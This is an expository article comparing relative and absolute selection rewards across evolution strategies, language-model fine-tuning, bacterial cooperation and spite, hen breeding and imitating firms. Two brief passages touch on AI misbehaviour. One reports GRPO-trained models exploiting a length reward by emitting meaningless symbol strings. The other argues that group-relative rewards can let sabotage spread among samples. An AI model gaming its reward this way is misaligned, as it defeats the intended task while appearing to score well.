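Rank weights limit the influence of outliers. According to *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012), extreme scores distort the update and can make the search settle too early. If a bug gives one of ten candidates a score of a million, an update based on raw scores depends almost entirely on that candidate's noise. With rank weights, the candidate gets a weight of +0.33, the same as if it had won by a small margin. The update also stays the same under any change to the scores that preserves their order, such as cubing them.

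*Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) describes two common alternatives. The first is linear rank weights, which equal rank/*N* − 0.5, where the worst candidate has rank 1 and the best has rank *N*. With ten candidates, the weights rise in equal steps from −0.4 to +0.5. The second is the z-score, the same calculation as GRPO's advantage but applied to candidates instead of answers.

The linear weights penalize last place more than sixth, but the Natural Evolution Strategies weights do not. *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019) uses the same formula and notes that it gives the whole lower half one value. Wierstra and colleagues found that the exact choice of rank weights was not crucial to performance, but the choice can matter a great deal when scores depend on luck.

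### How a gambler displaces better candidates

Suppose a safe candidate always scores 6, while a risky one scores 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4. An algorithm scores ten candidates once each and fills the next generation with copies of the best.

One gambler among nine safe candidates wins whenever it scores 10, which is 40% of the time. The safe candidates share the other 60%, so each wins less than 7% of the time. One safe candidate among nine gamblers wins only when all nine score 0, which has a probability of 0.6⁹, or about 1%. Gamblers therefore take over easily and are hard to displace, so selection replaces candidates that average 6 with candidates that average 4.

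Other schemes treat the lone gambler differently. The table shows the weight the gambler gets for each result, its average weight, and the average weight of each safe candidate. Selection favours whichever has the higher average.

| Scheme | Gambler scores 10 | Gambler scores 0 | Gambler's average | Each safe candidate's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy only the best | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
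| Natural Evolution Strategies weights | +0.33 | −0.10 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Linear rank weights | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| Z-score | +3 | −3 | −0.6 | +0.07 |
| Own score minus average of the others | +4 | −6 | −2 | +0.2 |

The first two schemes favour the gambler because they reward first place more than they penalize last place. Linear weights count against it because they depend on how many rivals a candidate beats, and the gambler beats each safe candidate only 40% of the time. But linear weights favour a different gambler that scores 7 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, because it beats each safe candidate 60% of the time even though it averages only 4.2. Z-scores also favour this second gambler, because it is the only candidate that differs from the rest and its z-score is +3 or −3 however large the gap. Of the five schemes, only the plain difference from the others' average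 still counts against it.

No set of rank weights can solve this in general. If the first gambler's good result were 1,000 instead of 10, its average would be 400 and a designer would probably want it to spread. But its ranks would be the same, so a scheme based on the ranks of single scores must treat the two gamblers alike and will be wrong about one of them. Ignoring the size of scores protects the update from outliers, but it also causes this error.

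### Winner-takes-all selection and risk

Economists had long conjectured that winner-takes-all contests, such as patent races, select for risk-takers. Biologists could make a similar argument about species in which few males breed. In *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) showed mathematically that whether the conjecture holds depends on the size of the group.

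In their first model, a very large population splits at random into groups, and the member with the highest result in each group produces that group's share of the next generation. A type is certain to take over if, in every mixed group, its chance of producing the winner is greater than its share of the group. This test gives the following results for the safe candidate and the gambler.

| Group size | Share of wins if all had equal chances | Lone gambler's chance of winning | Lone safe candidate's chance of winning | What spreads |
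|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 60% | Safe candidates |
| 3 | 33% | 40% | 36% | A mix, about 71% gamblers |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 22% | Gamblers |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 1% | Gamblers |

In pairs, the safe candidate wins if the one gambler it faces fails. In larger groups, at least one gambler is likely to score 10, and the safe candidate's 6 then earns nothing. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that when groups are large enough, selection favours the type more likely to reach very high results, almost regardless of how it does otherwise.

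Their second model has one contest for the whole population, and the winner's offspring make up the entire next generation, apart from rare mutations. This is the same as copying only the best of ten. From the numbers above, a lone gambler takes over the population 40% of the time and a lone safe candidate only 1%. If mutations in both directions are rare and equally common, the population therefore consists of gamblers about 97.5% of the time.

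A single contest can also fail to remove a type that is plainly worse. In an example from Dekel and Scotchmer, one type scores 1 or 2 with equal probability and the other scores 0 or 2. In a large population, someone almost always scores 2, so the lower score rarely affects who wins, and each type dominates about half the time. In many separate groups, the better type eventually takes over because some groups contain nobody who scores 2. Dekel and Scotchmer's guarantee that the riskier type dominates a single large contest applies only if that type sometimes achieves a result the other never can, as the gambler does with 10.

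Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, studies contestants who, unlike these candidates, choose how much risk to take as well as how hard to work. In equilibrium, they take too much risk and make little effort. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) explains why. The more the outcome depends on luck, the less a difference in effort affects who wins, so both contestants can save effort by taking more risk. A contestant who wrongly believes they are the more able one may take less risk, since luck helps the weaker contestant.

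Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the contestant with the most moderate output, which can sustain low risk and high effort. In the earlier example, this prize would favour a score of 6 over 0 or 10, but it would also penalize a candidate that reliably scored 10. It therefore suits a designer who knows roughly what a good result looks like.

Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) list this risk-taking as a robust prediction for a general class of contests, along with potential losses for whoever runs the contest. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, nevertheless find that when contestants can choose their own risks, a single prize for the winner produces more effort than any other division of the same budget. Their result compares ways of dividing prizes, so it does not show that a contest works better than an absolute reward. Evolution-strategy candidates have no effort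 to save, so only the theory's predictions about risk apply to them.

### Population-based training

In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a method that combines ordinary training with copying. They trained between 10 and 80 networks side by side, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate. The networks did not interact during the task, unlike those in later populations that played against one another. From time to time, the algorithm ranked them. A network in the bottom 20% replaced its parameters and settings with those of a random network in the top 20%, multiplied each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and went on training.

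Jaderberg and colleagues compared this with the same number of networks trained independently with random settings. On a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, the best agent's average score rose from 93% of human performance with independent training to 106% with their method. On four Atari games it rose from 147% to 181%, and on small StarCraft II tasks from 36% to 39%.

Copying from the top fifth favors gamblers less than copying only the best does. Suppose the algorithm ranked ten candidates on single scores, and one was a gambler that scores 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. It would gain one copy on average if it scored 10 and disappear if it scored 0. Its expected number after one round is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, so gamblers of this kind would tend to die out. The gambler that scores 7 with probability 0.6 would still spread, because its expected number is 1.2.

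Jaderberg and colleagues also reduced the role of luck by averaging each agent's results over its last ten episodes. A gambler that scores 10 or 0 needs at least seven good results out of ten to average more than 6, which happens about 5% of the time. Even if the algorithm copied only the best of ten candidates, a single safe candidate among nine such gamblers would now win about 37% of the time instead of 1%. Larger populations need more episodes, because among 100 gamblers the chance that at least one averages 7 or more over ten episodes is above 99%.

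Another version of their method required stronger evidence before copying. Each member compared its last ten results with those of one randomly chosen member, and copied that member only if the other's average was higher by a statistically significant margin.

Copying a lucky agent can help the population if the agent learned something from its luck. Jaderberg and colleagues write that agents that were lucky in exploration spread quickly, which benefits the whole population. For example, an agent that stumbles on the way through a maze and learns it keeps that knowledge in its parameters, so its copies know the way too. But when a gambler gets a high score, its copies inherit only a 40% chance of repeating it.

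Frequent comparison also favours settings that bring quick gains over those that give better results in the long run. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) illustrates this with the learning rate. Good hand-designed schedules often keep it high for much of training and lower it late. A member that lowers it early may be ahead at the next comparison, so its settings spread, and the population ends up worse than if the rate had stayed high for longer. This problem does not always arise. In a translation experiment by Jaderberg and colleagues, population-based training slightly beat a carefully hand-tuned schedule, scoring 22.65 against 22.30 on a standard measure of translation quality. They also found that populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results, and that 20 to 40 members were enough for consistent gains.

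### Language models tuned by evolution strategies

Until recently, researchers considered evolution strategies impractical for networks with billions of parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) applied them to every parameter of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 candidates per step. To keep the method simple, it used z-scores instead of rank weights. Each candidate always chose the most probable next word, so its score on a given question did not depend on chance. A candidate could still benefit from the choice of questions in a batch, but not from random variation in its wording.

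The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. All the methods used the same number of training evaluations. Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings of PPO and GRPO separately for each model but used the same settings for evolution strategies on every model. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by four of their seven models.

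| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers without checking whether the answers were correct. GRPO with little or no penalty for moving away from the original model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without such a penalty and did not produce nonsense. They suggest that this is because evolution strategies improve the average score across many nearby parameter settings. A setting that exploits the reward but whose neighbours score poorly then has little effect on the update, whereas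 a rule that copied only the best candidate could select it immediately. The experiment used one model and one simple reward, so it gives only limited support for this explanation.

Sarkar and colleagues made much larger populations practical with EGGROLL, a method that builds each candidate's noise from small matrices. To score a candidate on a batch of questions, they subtract the population's average on each question from the candidate's score, divide by one standard deviation for the whole batch, and average the results. Using a single standard deviation avoids the extra weight that GRPO gives to very easy and very hard questions. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the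 2025 edition. With Qwen models, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally well.

EGGROLL's published code tests every piece of noise twice on the same questions, once added to the parameters and once subtracted, and uses the difference in score. This cancels the difficulty of the questions but doubles the work. Kaya and Hashemi instead test each piece once and subtract the average score of the other candidates. With a 14-billion-parameter model and about 29 hours of training, their version completed about 523 updates on average instead of 200, and accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 44.7% to 52.8%. With the same number of evaluations instead of the same time, 13 of 14 comparisons between the two versions showed no clear difference, so the benefit came from needing less computation to compare candidates.

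Both versions then standardize the scores, as in z-scores. In the gambler example, this could favour the wrong candidate. That example is extreme because the safe candidates all score the same, so the gambler alone determines the standard deviation. In a real population, scores differ for many reasons, so one candidate has less influence. Kaya and Hashemi compared the average updates with and without standardization in parts of a small language model and found a cosine similarity of 0.9997, where 1 means the same direction.

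Scoring whole candidates also allows rewards that depend on several outputs together. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to train models to judge their own knowledge. The reward depends on whether a model's answer to a question agrees with its separate statement about whether it knows the answer.

### When only the best result matters

Some designers have good reason to prefer the gambler. If ten gamblers each try once, the chance that at least one scores 10 is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99.4%, while ten safe candidates never produce anything better than 6. Someone looking for a single proof, molecule or fast program can keep the best result and discard the rest. Selecting for a strong upper tail is then correct, if failures do little harm and the designer can recognize a success.

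Language-model researchers measure this kind of success with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a question is correct. Sarkar and colleagues show that EGGROLL can train for it directly, which they describe as difficult with GRPO. Suppose one model always solves half of the questions and never solves the others, while a second has a 30% chance of solving any question on each attempt. With one attempt per question, the first model solves 50% and the second 30%. With ten, the first still solves 50%, but the second solves about 97%. The second model would be better for a mathematician with an automatic proof checker, and the first for a patient who asks one medical question and acts on the answer.

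## Bacteria and hens selected within and between groups

Candidates in an evolution strategy never interact, but animals and microbes usually live among the rivals they compete with for a place in the next generation, and they can feed, crowd, peck or poison one another. Whether selection favours helping or harming depends partly on the scale of competition, meaning whether individuals compete for those places within their own group or across the whole population.

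Under local competition, every group sends the same number of offspring to the next generation. A group that produces twice as much as its neighbour has no advantage, so an individual can leave more descendants only by outdoing members of its own group. This corresponds to subtracting a group's average from each reward, as GRPO does. Under global competition, groups contribute in proportion to what they produce, so an individual's output counts in full whichever group it belongs to.

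### Helpers in groups of four

Suppose everyone lives in a group of four and starts with 1 offspring. A helper gives up 1 so that each of the other three gains 2. In a group of helpers, each member ends with 1 − 1 + 3 × 2 = 6, while each member of a group without helpers keeps 1. If half the groups are all helpers and half have none, global competition raises the share of helpers from 50% to 6/7, or 86%. Under local competition the share stays at 50%, because both kinds of group fill the same number of places.

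Helpers do worse in mixed groups. With three helpers and one non-helper, each helper receives gifts from two others and ends with 4 offspring. The non-helper receives gifts from three, gives up nothing and ends with 7. Helpers produce 12 of the group's 19 offspring, so their share falls from 75% to 63%. The gap of 3 matches the accounting rule, because helping lowers the helper's own result by 1 and raises the others' average by 2.

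The next table shows the share of helpers after one generation in a large population that starts with 50% helpers. In the last column, groups contribute to the next generation in proportion to their output, but the members of each group divide its places equally.

| How groups form | Local competition | Global competition | Global competition with equal shares inside each group |
|---|---|---|---|
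| All members are of one type | 50% | 86% | 86% |
| Members come together at random | 33% | 43% | 59% |

The three schemes correspond to a relative score, an absolute reward and a team reward. When groups form at random, helpers decline even under global competition, because a helper gives up 1 and is no more likely than anyone else to have helpful neighbours. They decline more under local competition. With equal shares, a helper's group gains 5 in total and the helper's own type gets its share of that gain, so helpers spread even when groups form at random.

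The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s how alike neighbours must be for help to spread. *Developments in the theory of social evolution* (Gardner, 2004) gives his rule as *RB* > *C*, where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* is the benefit to the recipients and *R* is their relatedness to the helper. *R* is 0 if recipients carry the helper's genes no more often than the population average, and 1 if they are clones of the helper. In the example *B* is 6 and *C* is 1, so under global competition helpers spread if *R* is above 1/6.

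### Bacteria that share iron

In most populations, relatedness and the scale of competition change together. Offspring that stay near their birthplace live among relatives, but they also compete with those relatives for food and space. Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling separated the two in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2004.

Griffin and colleagues used *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. When iron is scarce, its cells release molecules called siderophores, which bind iron so that cells can take it up. Any cell nearby can use the bound iron, including cells that make no siderophores. They compared a normal strain with a mutant that does not make the main siderophore. This siderophore is green, so they could tell cooperators from cheats by colony colour.

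Preliminary tests confirmed that making siderophores helps other bacteria but burdens the producer. Where iron was plentiful, the mutant outgrew the normal strain, which shows the burden. Where iron was scarce, cultures containing the normal strain grew denser than cultures of the mutant alone, and the mutant grew better when mixed with the normal strain.

The main experiment began with equal numbers of both strains, spread over 12 tubes of iron-poor liquid. For high relatedness, the researchers started each tube with one strain. For lower relatedness, they put both strains in every tube at first, and later started each tube from two colonies picked at random. After 24 hours of growth, or about seven bacterial generations, they chose the founders of the next set of tubes in one of two ways:

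- For global competition, they mixed the contents of all the tubes, spread the mixture on a single plate and picked colonies from it at random. A tube with denser growth therefore supplied more of the founders.
- For local competition, they spread each tube on its own plate and took the same number of colonies from each.

They repeated this for six rounds and ran each of the four combinations four times. Cooperators rose above their initial 50% only when each tube held one strain and competition was global. With one strain per tube and local competition, their share did not change significantly, because a tube of cooperators and a tube of cheats supplied the same number of founders. When tubes could hold both strains, cheats gained under both scales of competition, but more under local competition. Relatedness made less difference when competition was local. Relatedness, the scale of competition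 and their interaction explained 94% of the variation in the final share of cooperators.

All of this matches the helper table, where helpers gain in one cell, stay level in another and lose in the two where groups are mixed. The gap between the mixed and unmixed rows is 43 percentage points under global competition but 17 under local competition.

*Microbial Primer*, a review of cooperation in bacteria, describes a very repeatable pattern in which cooperators win at high relatedness and cheats win at low relatedness. Another experiment, *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria*, kept cooperators and cheats in direct competition within one population and varied the food supply. Cooperators did better relative to cheats when food was plentiful, but they did not overtake them at any level of supply. Reducing the burden of helping or making help more productive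 did not let cooperators win while only success relative to others in the group counted.

In nature, the two factors can cancel out. In 1992, Peter Taylor showed mathematically that in the simplest models, the advantage of living among relatives exactly equals the disadvantage of competing with them, whatever share of offspring moves away. Kümmerli, Gardner and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Limited Dispersal, Budding Dispersal, and Cooperation* and found the predicted cancellation. But cooperation spread when individuals moved in groups, because relatives stayed together while a productive group's surplus members could leave and compete with strangers.

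Stopping members of a group from gaining at one another's expense also favours help. Kümmerli and colleagues (2010) did this by randomizing reproductive success within groups of the same bacterium, and siderophore producers did better although relatedness was unchanged. Their treatment resembles the last column of the helper table, because a cheat no longer wins extra places by outgrowing its neighbours.

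### Hens selected by the cage

Laying hens in shared cages can injure and kill one another by pecking, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. A breeder who selects the best layer from each cage may make this worse. Suppose four calm hens share a cage and lay 200 eggs each. If one of them pecks, she gets more of the feed and lays 10 more eggs, but each of her cage mates lays 50 fewer. She lays 210 and they lay 150 each, so the breeder selects her. Pecking hens lay more than calm hens in any cage that has both, so the breeder keeps selecting them. If her descendants fill the cage and the effects add up, each hen lays 200 + 10 − (3 × 50) = 60 eggs.

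Keeping each hen in her own cage removes the reward for pecking but doesn't select against it. A hen that would attack cage mates lays as well as a calm hen when each is caged alone, so the breeder cannot tell them apart until they share a cage.

William Muir, an American animal breeder, selected whole cages instead. His experiment, described in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996), started in 1982 with White Leghorns, a common laying breed. Muir housed each cock's daughters together in one cage and kept or rejected the family as a unit. He housed an unselected line in one-bird cages for comparison.

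| Selected line in shared cages | At the start of the comparison | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per 100 days | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

The mortality figures come from the second and sixth generations, and most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third. By the sixth, selected hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens living alone, 9.1% of which died. Muir concluded that trimming the beaks of the selected line would probably not reduce deaths further.

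Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. At the old laying rate of 52 eggs per 100 days, a hen that survives 348 days lays about 181. The higher laying rate accounts for the rest of the rise to 237. The eggs did not get heavier.

The experiment kept no unselected hens in shared cages over the same years, so better housing or care could account for part of the fall in deaths. It also didn't include a line bred from the best individual in each shared cage. The results show that selecting cages can work quickly, but they don't measure how much worse the usual method would have done in the same conditions.

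### Group selection or kin selection

Muir called the method group selection. One objection is that the cage mates were sisters or half-sisters, so a hen that left them unharmed was sparing copies of her own genes. On this view, kin selection explains the result without a separate process acting on groups. In a companion paper on the behaviour of the same line, Craig and Muir (1996) themselves write that the selection used information about "kin's group performance".

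Relatedness certainly made the selection more effective. A breeder who chooses among cages can act only on differences between cages, and when cages are filled with strangers, those differences largely average out. If *n* is the number of hens in a cage, the share of genetic variation that lies between cages is

(1 + (*n* − 1)*R*)/*n*

Craig and Muir kept 12 hens in each cage. About 8% of the variation would lie between such cages with unrelated hens, compared with 31% with half-sisters, for which *R* is 1/4.

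The usual reply is that group selection and kin selection are two ways of calculating the same result. In the helper example with random groups and global competition, the share of helpers falls from 50% to 43%. A group selectionist would say that groups with more helpers produce more offspring, which adds 9 percentage points, but helpers do worse than non-helpers within each mixed group, which subtracts 16. A kin selectionist would say that *R* is 0, so *RB* is less than *C* and helping cannot spread. Both methods also give 1/6 as the value of *R* at which the share of helpers stays constant.

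Gardner describes the two methods as mathematically equivalent and calls the dispute between them "empirically empty". In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner quote the biologist Alan Grafen as saying that the difference of approach is "purely didactic". The practical lesson for a breeder is the same with either method. Judging each cage as a unit penalizes a hen for the damage she does to her cage mates, and filling each cage with relatives speeds up the response to selection.

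### Hamilton's account of spite

Hamilton's rule also covers spite, where *C* is positive and *B* is negative, so *RB* can exceed *C* only if *R* is negative too. Biologists long found this puzzling because they thought of relatedness as the probability that two individuals inherited the same gene from an ancestor, and a probability cannot be negative. In 1970, after discussions with George Price, the author of the Price equation, Hamilton published a version of the rule in which relatedness is a comparison with the average:

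*R* = (how often the recipient carries the actor's gene − average among competitors)/(1 − average among competitors)

Suppose one member of a population of four carries a gene for spite. The average frequency is 1/4 and each of the other three has a frequency of 0, so *R* = (0 − 1/4)/(1 − 1/4) = −1/3. Harming any of them makes the gene more common, because they carry it less often than average. In a population of *N* with no other family ties, the same calculation gives

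*R* = −1/(*N* − 1)

Selection therefore favors spite if the harm is more than *N* − 1 times the actor's own loss. This is the accounting rule again, with the subtraction arising because the next generation has a limited number of places.

Hamilton thought spite could matter only in tiny populations. Among 1,000 animals, *R* is about −0.001, so a spiteful act would have to reduce the victim's fitness by 999 times as much as the actor's for selection merely to be neutral. Hamilton called spite the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree", meaning that it might drive a dwindling species extinct but would have little effect on how a thriving one evolved.

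### Why local competition favours spite

Andy Gardner and Stuart West argued in *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) that the relevant population is the set of individuals who compete with one another. Spite can therefore evolve in a large species if its members compete in small groups. If 1,000 animals live in groups of four and each group fills the same number of places, then *N* is 4 and *R* is −1/3, however many other groups there are.

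Competition can also be partly local. Let *a* be the share of competition that takes place within the group, and *k* the share of the group that consists of the actor and its clones. For harm that spares the clones, Gardner gives the relatedness to the victims as

*R* = −*ak*/(1 − *ak*)

For a lone actor in a large population divided into groups of four, *k* is 1/4. When all competition is global, *R* is 0 and selection never favors costly harm. When half the competition is local, *R* is −1/7, so selection favors harm only if it is more than seven times the cost. When all competition is local, the harm must be more than three times the cost. If the actor's clones make up half the group and all competition is local, *R* is −1, and the harm only has to exceed the cost.

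Gardner and West used this argument to reinterpret several known behaviours. In some species of fig wasp, wingless males hatch, mate and die inside a single fig, and their jaws can cut a rival in half. The males compete only with others in the same fig, while the females fly off and compete for new figs across a wide area. A model by Klaus Reinhold had shown that selection can favour lethal fights against unrelated males even when they reduce the fighter's own fitness overall. Gardner and West pointed out that the model assumes that all competition is local, which makes unrelated rivals negatively related to the fighter. The explanation requires males to distinguish brothers from strangers, which nobody had tested when Gardner and West wrote.

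Robert Boyd objected in 1982 that much apparent spite is selfishness, because an animal that weakens its neighbours faces less competition afterwards. Gardner and West replied that the negative value of *R* already includes this reduction in competition, so it should not be counted again as a private benefit. The disagreement is about what to count as the actor's loss of fitness, as in the later argument by Patel and colleagues about animals that seize too much territory. It doesn't affect the prediction that harm becomes more common as competition becomes more local.

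Confirmed cases outside humans remain few. Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic ultimatum game*, list certain bacteria, parasitoid wasps and red fire ants.

### Bacteria that poison their rivals

Inglis, Garfjeld Roberts and colleagues (2011) tested the prediction in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, using almost the same design as the siderophore experiment. One strain made a toxin that it was immune to but the other strain was not. Making the toxin lowers a cell's fitness, and the cell may have to burst to release it. The researchers again started with equal numbers of the two strains, put one or both in each tube, and made competition local or global. They ran five rounds of selection with six replicates.

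| Strains per tube | Competition | Siderophore producers | Toxin producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Global | Rose | Died out |
| One | Local | No significant change | No significant change |
| Up to two | Global | Fell | Rose |
| Up to two | Local | Fell further | Rose |

Toxin producers did better on average under local competition, as predicted. When strains grew in separate tubes and competed globally, making the toxin slowed the producers' growth, but the toxin reached no sensitive cells, and the faster-growing sensitive strain replaced the producers in every replicate. Local competition prevented that loss because the producers' slower growth didn't reduce the number of founders their tubes supplied.

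Access to victims had a larger effect than the scale of competition, and producers gained in mixed tubes even when competition was global. The mathematical model in the same paper explains why. In it, making the toxin slows a strain's growth by *c*, and exposure slows the sensitive strain by *k*. Each tube starts from two randomly chosen cells, and *p* is the share of producers in the whole population. A sensitive cell shares its tube with a producer with probability *p*, so it loses *pk* on average, while a producer always loses *c*. When both effects are small, producers therefore spread under global competition if *p* is greater than *c*/*k*. If *c* is 1% and *k* is 10%, they must make up more than 10% of the population. When competition is entirely local, they spread from any starting share if *k* is greater than *c*.

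Global competition thus prevents rare poisoners from becoming established, but doesn't reliably remove common ones. Immunity comes with the toxin genes, and it helps a cell more when more of its neighbours are poisonous. The producers in the experiment started at 50% of the population, well above the share at which immunity could outweigh the disadvantage of making the toxin. The model also predicts that the scale of competition matters less at such a high starting share than when producers are rare, so the experiment was a demanding test of the effect of scale.

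Inglis, Brown and Buckling note in *Spite Versus Cheats* that the same competitive conditions can favour both poisoning (producing toxins) and cheating (failing to make siderophores).

### Where the likeness to training rewards holds

Local competition and group-normalized rewards share their basic arithmetic. A relative score gives each other sample's reward a weight of −1/(*G* − 1), which is Hamilton's relatedness in a population of *G*. In both cases, a group whose members all score the same has no effect, however high the score. The two differ in what competes. A mixed tube contains strains with different genes, and one strain can replace the other. The samples in a GRPO group are all copies of one policy, but they make random choices, and an update makes the choices of higher-scoring samples more likely. Behaviours therefore compete within the group as strains do in a mixed tube, and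 sabotage can spread even among identical copies. By descent, the group is more like a tube with a single strain, where a biologist would expect cooperation if competition were global and no change if it were local.

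## Firms that copy the most profitable rival

Hens and bacteria pass on their behaviour by reproducing, but behaviour also spreads when firms copy their most profitable competitor. A strategy can then spread because it earns more than the others, even if it earns less than firms earned before. In a small market, this can leave every firm poorer.

### A market with two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If the firms make *q*₁ and *q*₂ units, the first earns *q*₁ × (12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂). When its rival makes 4 units, this is *q*₁ × (8 − *q*₁), which is highest when *q*₁ is 4. If both make 4, neither can earn more by changing only its own output, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Economists call it the Cournot equilibrium, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed such markets in 1838.

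| First firm's output | Second firm's output | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two firms each make 4 units and one adds a fifth, its profit falls by 1 and its rival's falls by 4, so it now earns more than the other firm. If the rival copies it, both earn 10, and either can get ahead again by making 6 units.

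The first firm's lead over the second is

*q*₁(12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂) − *q*₂(12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂) = *q*₁(12 − *q*₁) − *q*₂(12 − *q*₂)

The first firm controls only the first term on the right, which is highest when *q*₁ is 6. A firm that wants the largest possible lead therefore makes 6 units whatever its rival does. If both firms do this, the price is zero and neither makes a profit. If one of them then cuts its output to 5, its own profit rises from 0 to 5 but its rival's rises from 0 to 6, so a firm that cares only about its lead has no reason to cut.

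Customers benefit when each firm raises its output from 4 units to 6. Their benefit is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid, which in this market equals half the square of total output, so it rises from 32 to 72. The firms lose 32 between them and the customers gain 40, so harm to comparators is not always harm overall, although pecking among hens has no such beneficiaries. If the firms instead agreed to make 3 units each, they would earn 36 between them, but their customers' benefit would fall to 18.

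### Schaffer's test for small populations

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, selection keeps out any rare newcomer that does something else. The original definition assumes an infinite population, in which one newcomer has no effect on what the others earn on average. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extends the definition to populations small enough for a newcomer to matter. In a population of *N*, a strategy is stable if every possible newcomer would satisfy

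newcomer's payoff < payoff of each of the *N* − 1 others, now that the newcomer is there

The test compares the newcomer's profit with its rival's and ignores what any firm earned before the newcomer arrived. In the two-firm market, making 4 units fails the test because a newcomer that makes 5 earns 15 while its rival earns 12. Making 6 passes against any smaller output. For example, a newcomer that makes 4 against a rival that makes 6 would raise its own profit from 0 to 8, but the rival would earn 12, so selection would remove the newcomer even though both firms would earn more than before.

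### Why imitation drives profits to zero

This can happen even if firms don't want to beat their rivals. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996) studies firms that tend to copy successful competitors and occasionally try something else at random. In the long run, they all produce the Walrasian output, at which the price equals the cost of making one more unit. In the example above, that is 6 units each.

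This happens because all firms sell at the same price. As long as the price is above cost, the firm that sells the most earns the most, so the others copy its output and the price falls. If the price drops below cost, the firm that sells the least loses the least, so the others copy that firm instead. In both cases, the firms overlook the effect of their own output on the price. Suppose both firms make 4 units and one tries 6. It earns 12 and its rival earns 8, so the rival switches to 6 and both profits fall to zero. If one of them later tries 4 again, it earns less than its rival and goes back to 6.

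The theorem depends on the firms having identical costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, proved that with even the slightest cost difference, every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount occurs some of the time in the long run. Output can fall, for example, when one firm has slightly lower costs than its rivals. That firm earns the most when all produce equally, and still does after a small cut in its output, so its rivals copy the cut. But when Apesteguia and colleagues tested this in laboratory markets, the Walrasian outcome still predicted people's behavior well.

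### What people did when they could see rivals' profits

Huck, Normann and Oechssler tested imitation with 120 people in Berlin, as reported in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1997), a working paper for a study published in 1999. Each person ran one of four firms in a market for 40 periods. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. In each period after the first, each person had a two-thirds chance of being allowed to change output. The experimenters paid people according to their own profits, with no bonus for beating anyone.

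In this market, four firms that colluded perfectly would produce 49.5 units in total. The Cournot equilibrium is 79.2 units, and profits reach zero at 99. The table shows average total output over the last 20 periods.

| What people knew about demand and costs | Could not see each rival's output and profit | Could see them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 82.6 | 91.6 |
| Only that conditions were constant and the same for all, and that price fell as output rose | – | 96.4 |
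| Nothing | 93.6 | 138.9 |

The top row gives the cleanest comparison. Seeing rivals' results raised output by 9 units, and a firm producing a quarter of each total would earn about 170 instead of 339. The 138.9 is harder to interpret because people in that condition lost money in almost every period, and Huck and colleagues suspected that some did not understand the situation. They therefore added the condition in the middle row. Its average was close to the predicted 99 after they excluded one group in which a player kept producing very large quantities.

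Few people were consistent imitators. Of the 24 who had full information, 16 detectably moved towards the output that would have earned them the most given their rivals' previous output, and only six moved towards the output of the most profitable firm. Huck and colleagues suggest that this minority may account for the higher output. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999) also tested imitation in a Cournot market and found players rather reluctant to copy successful rivals.

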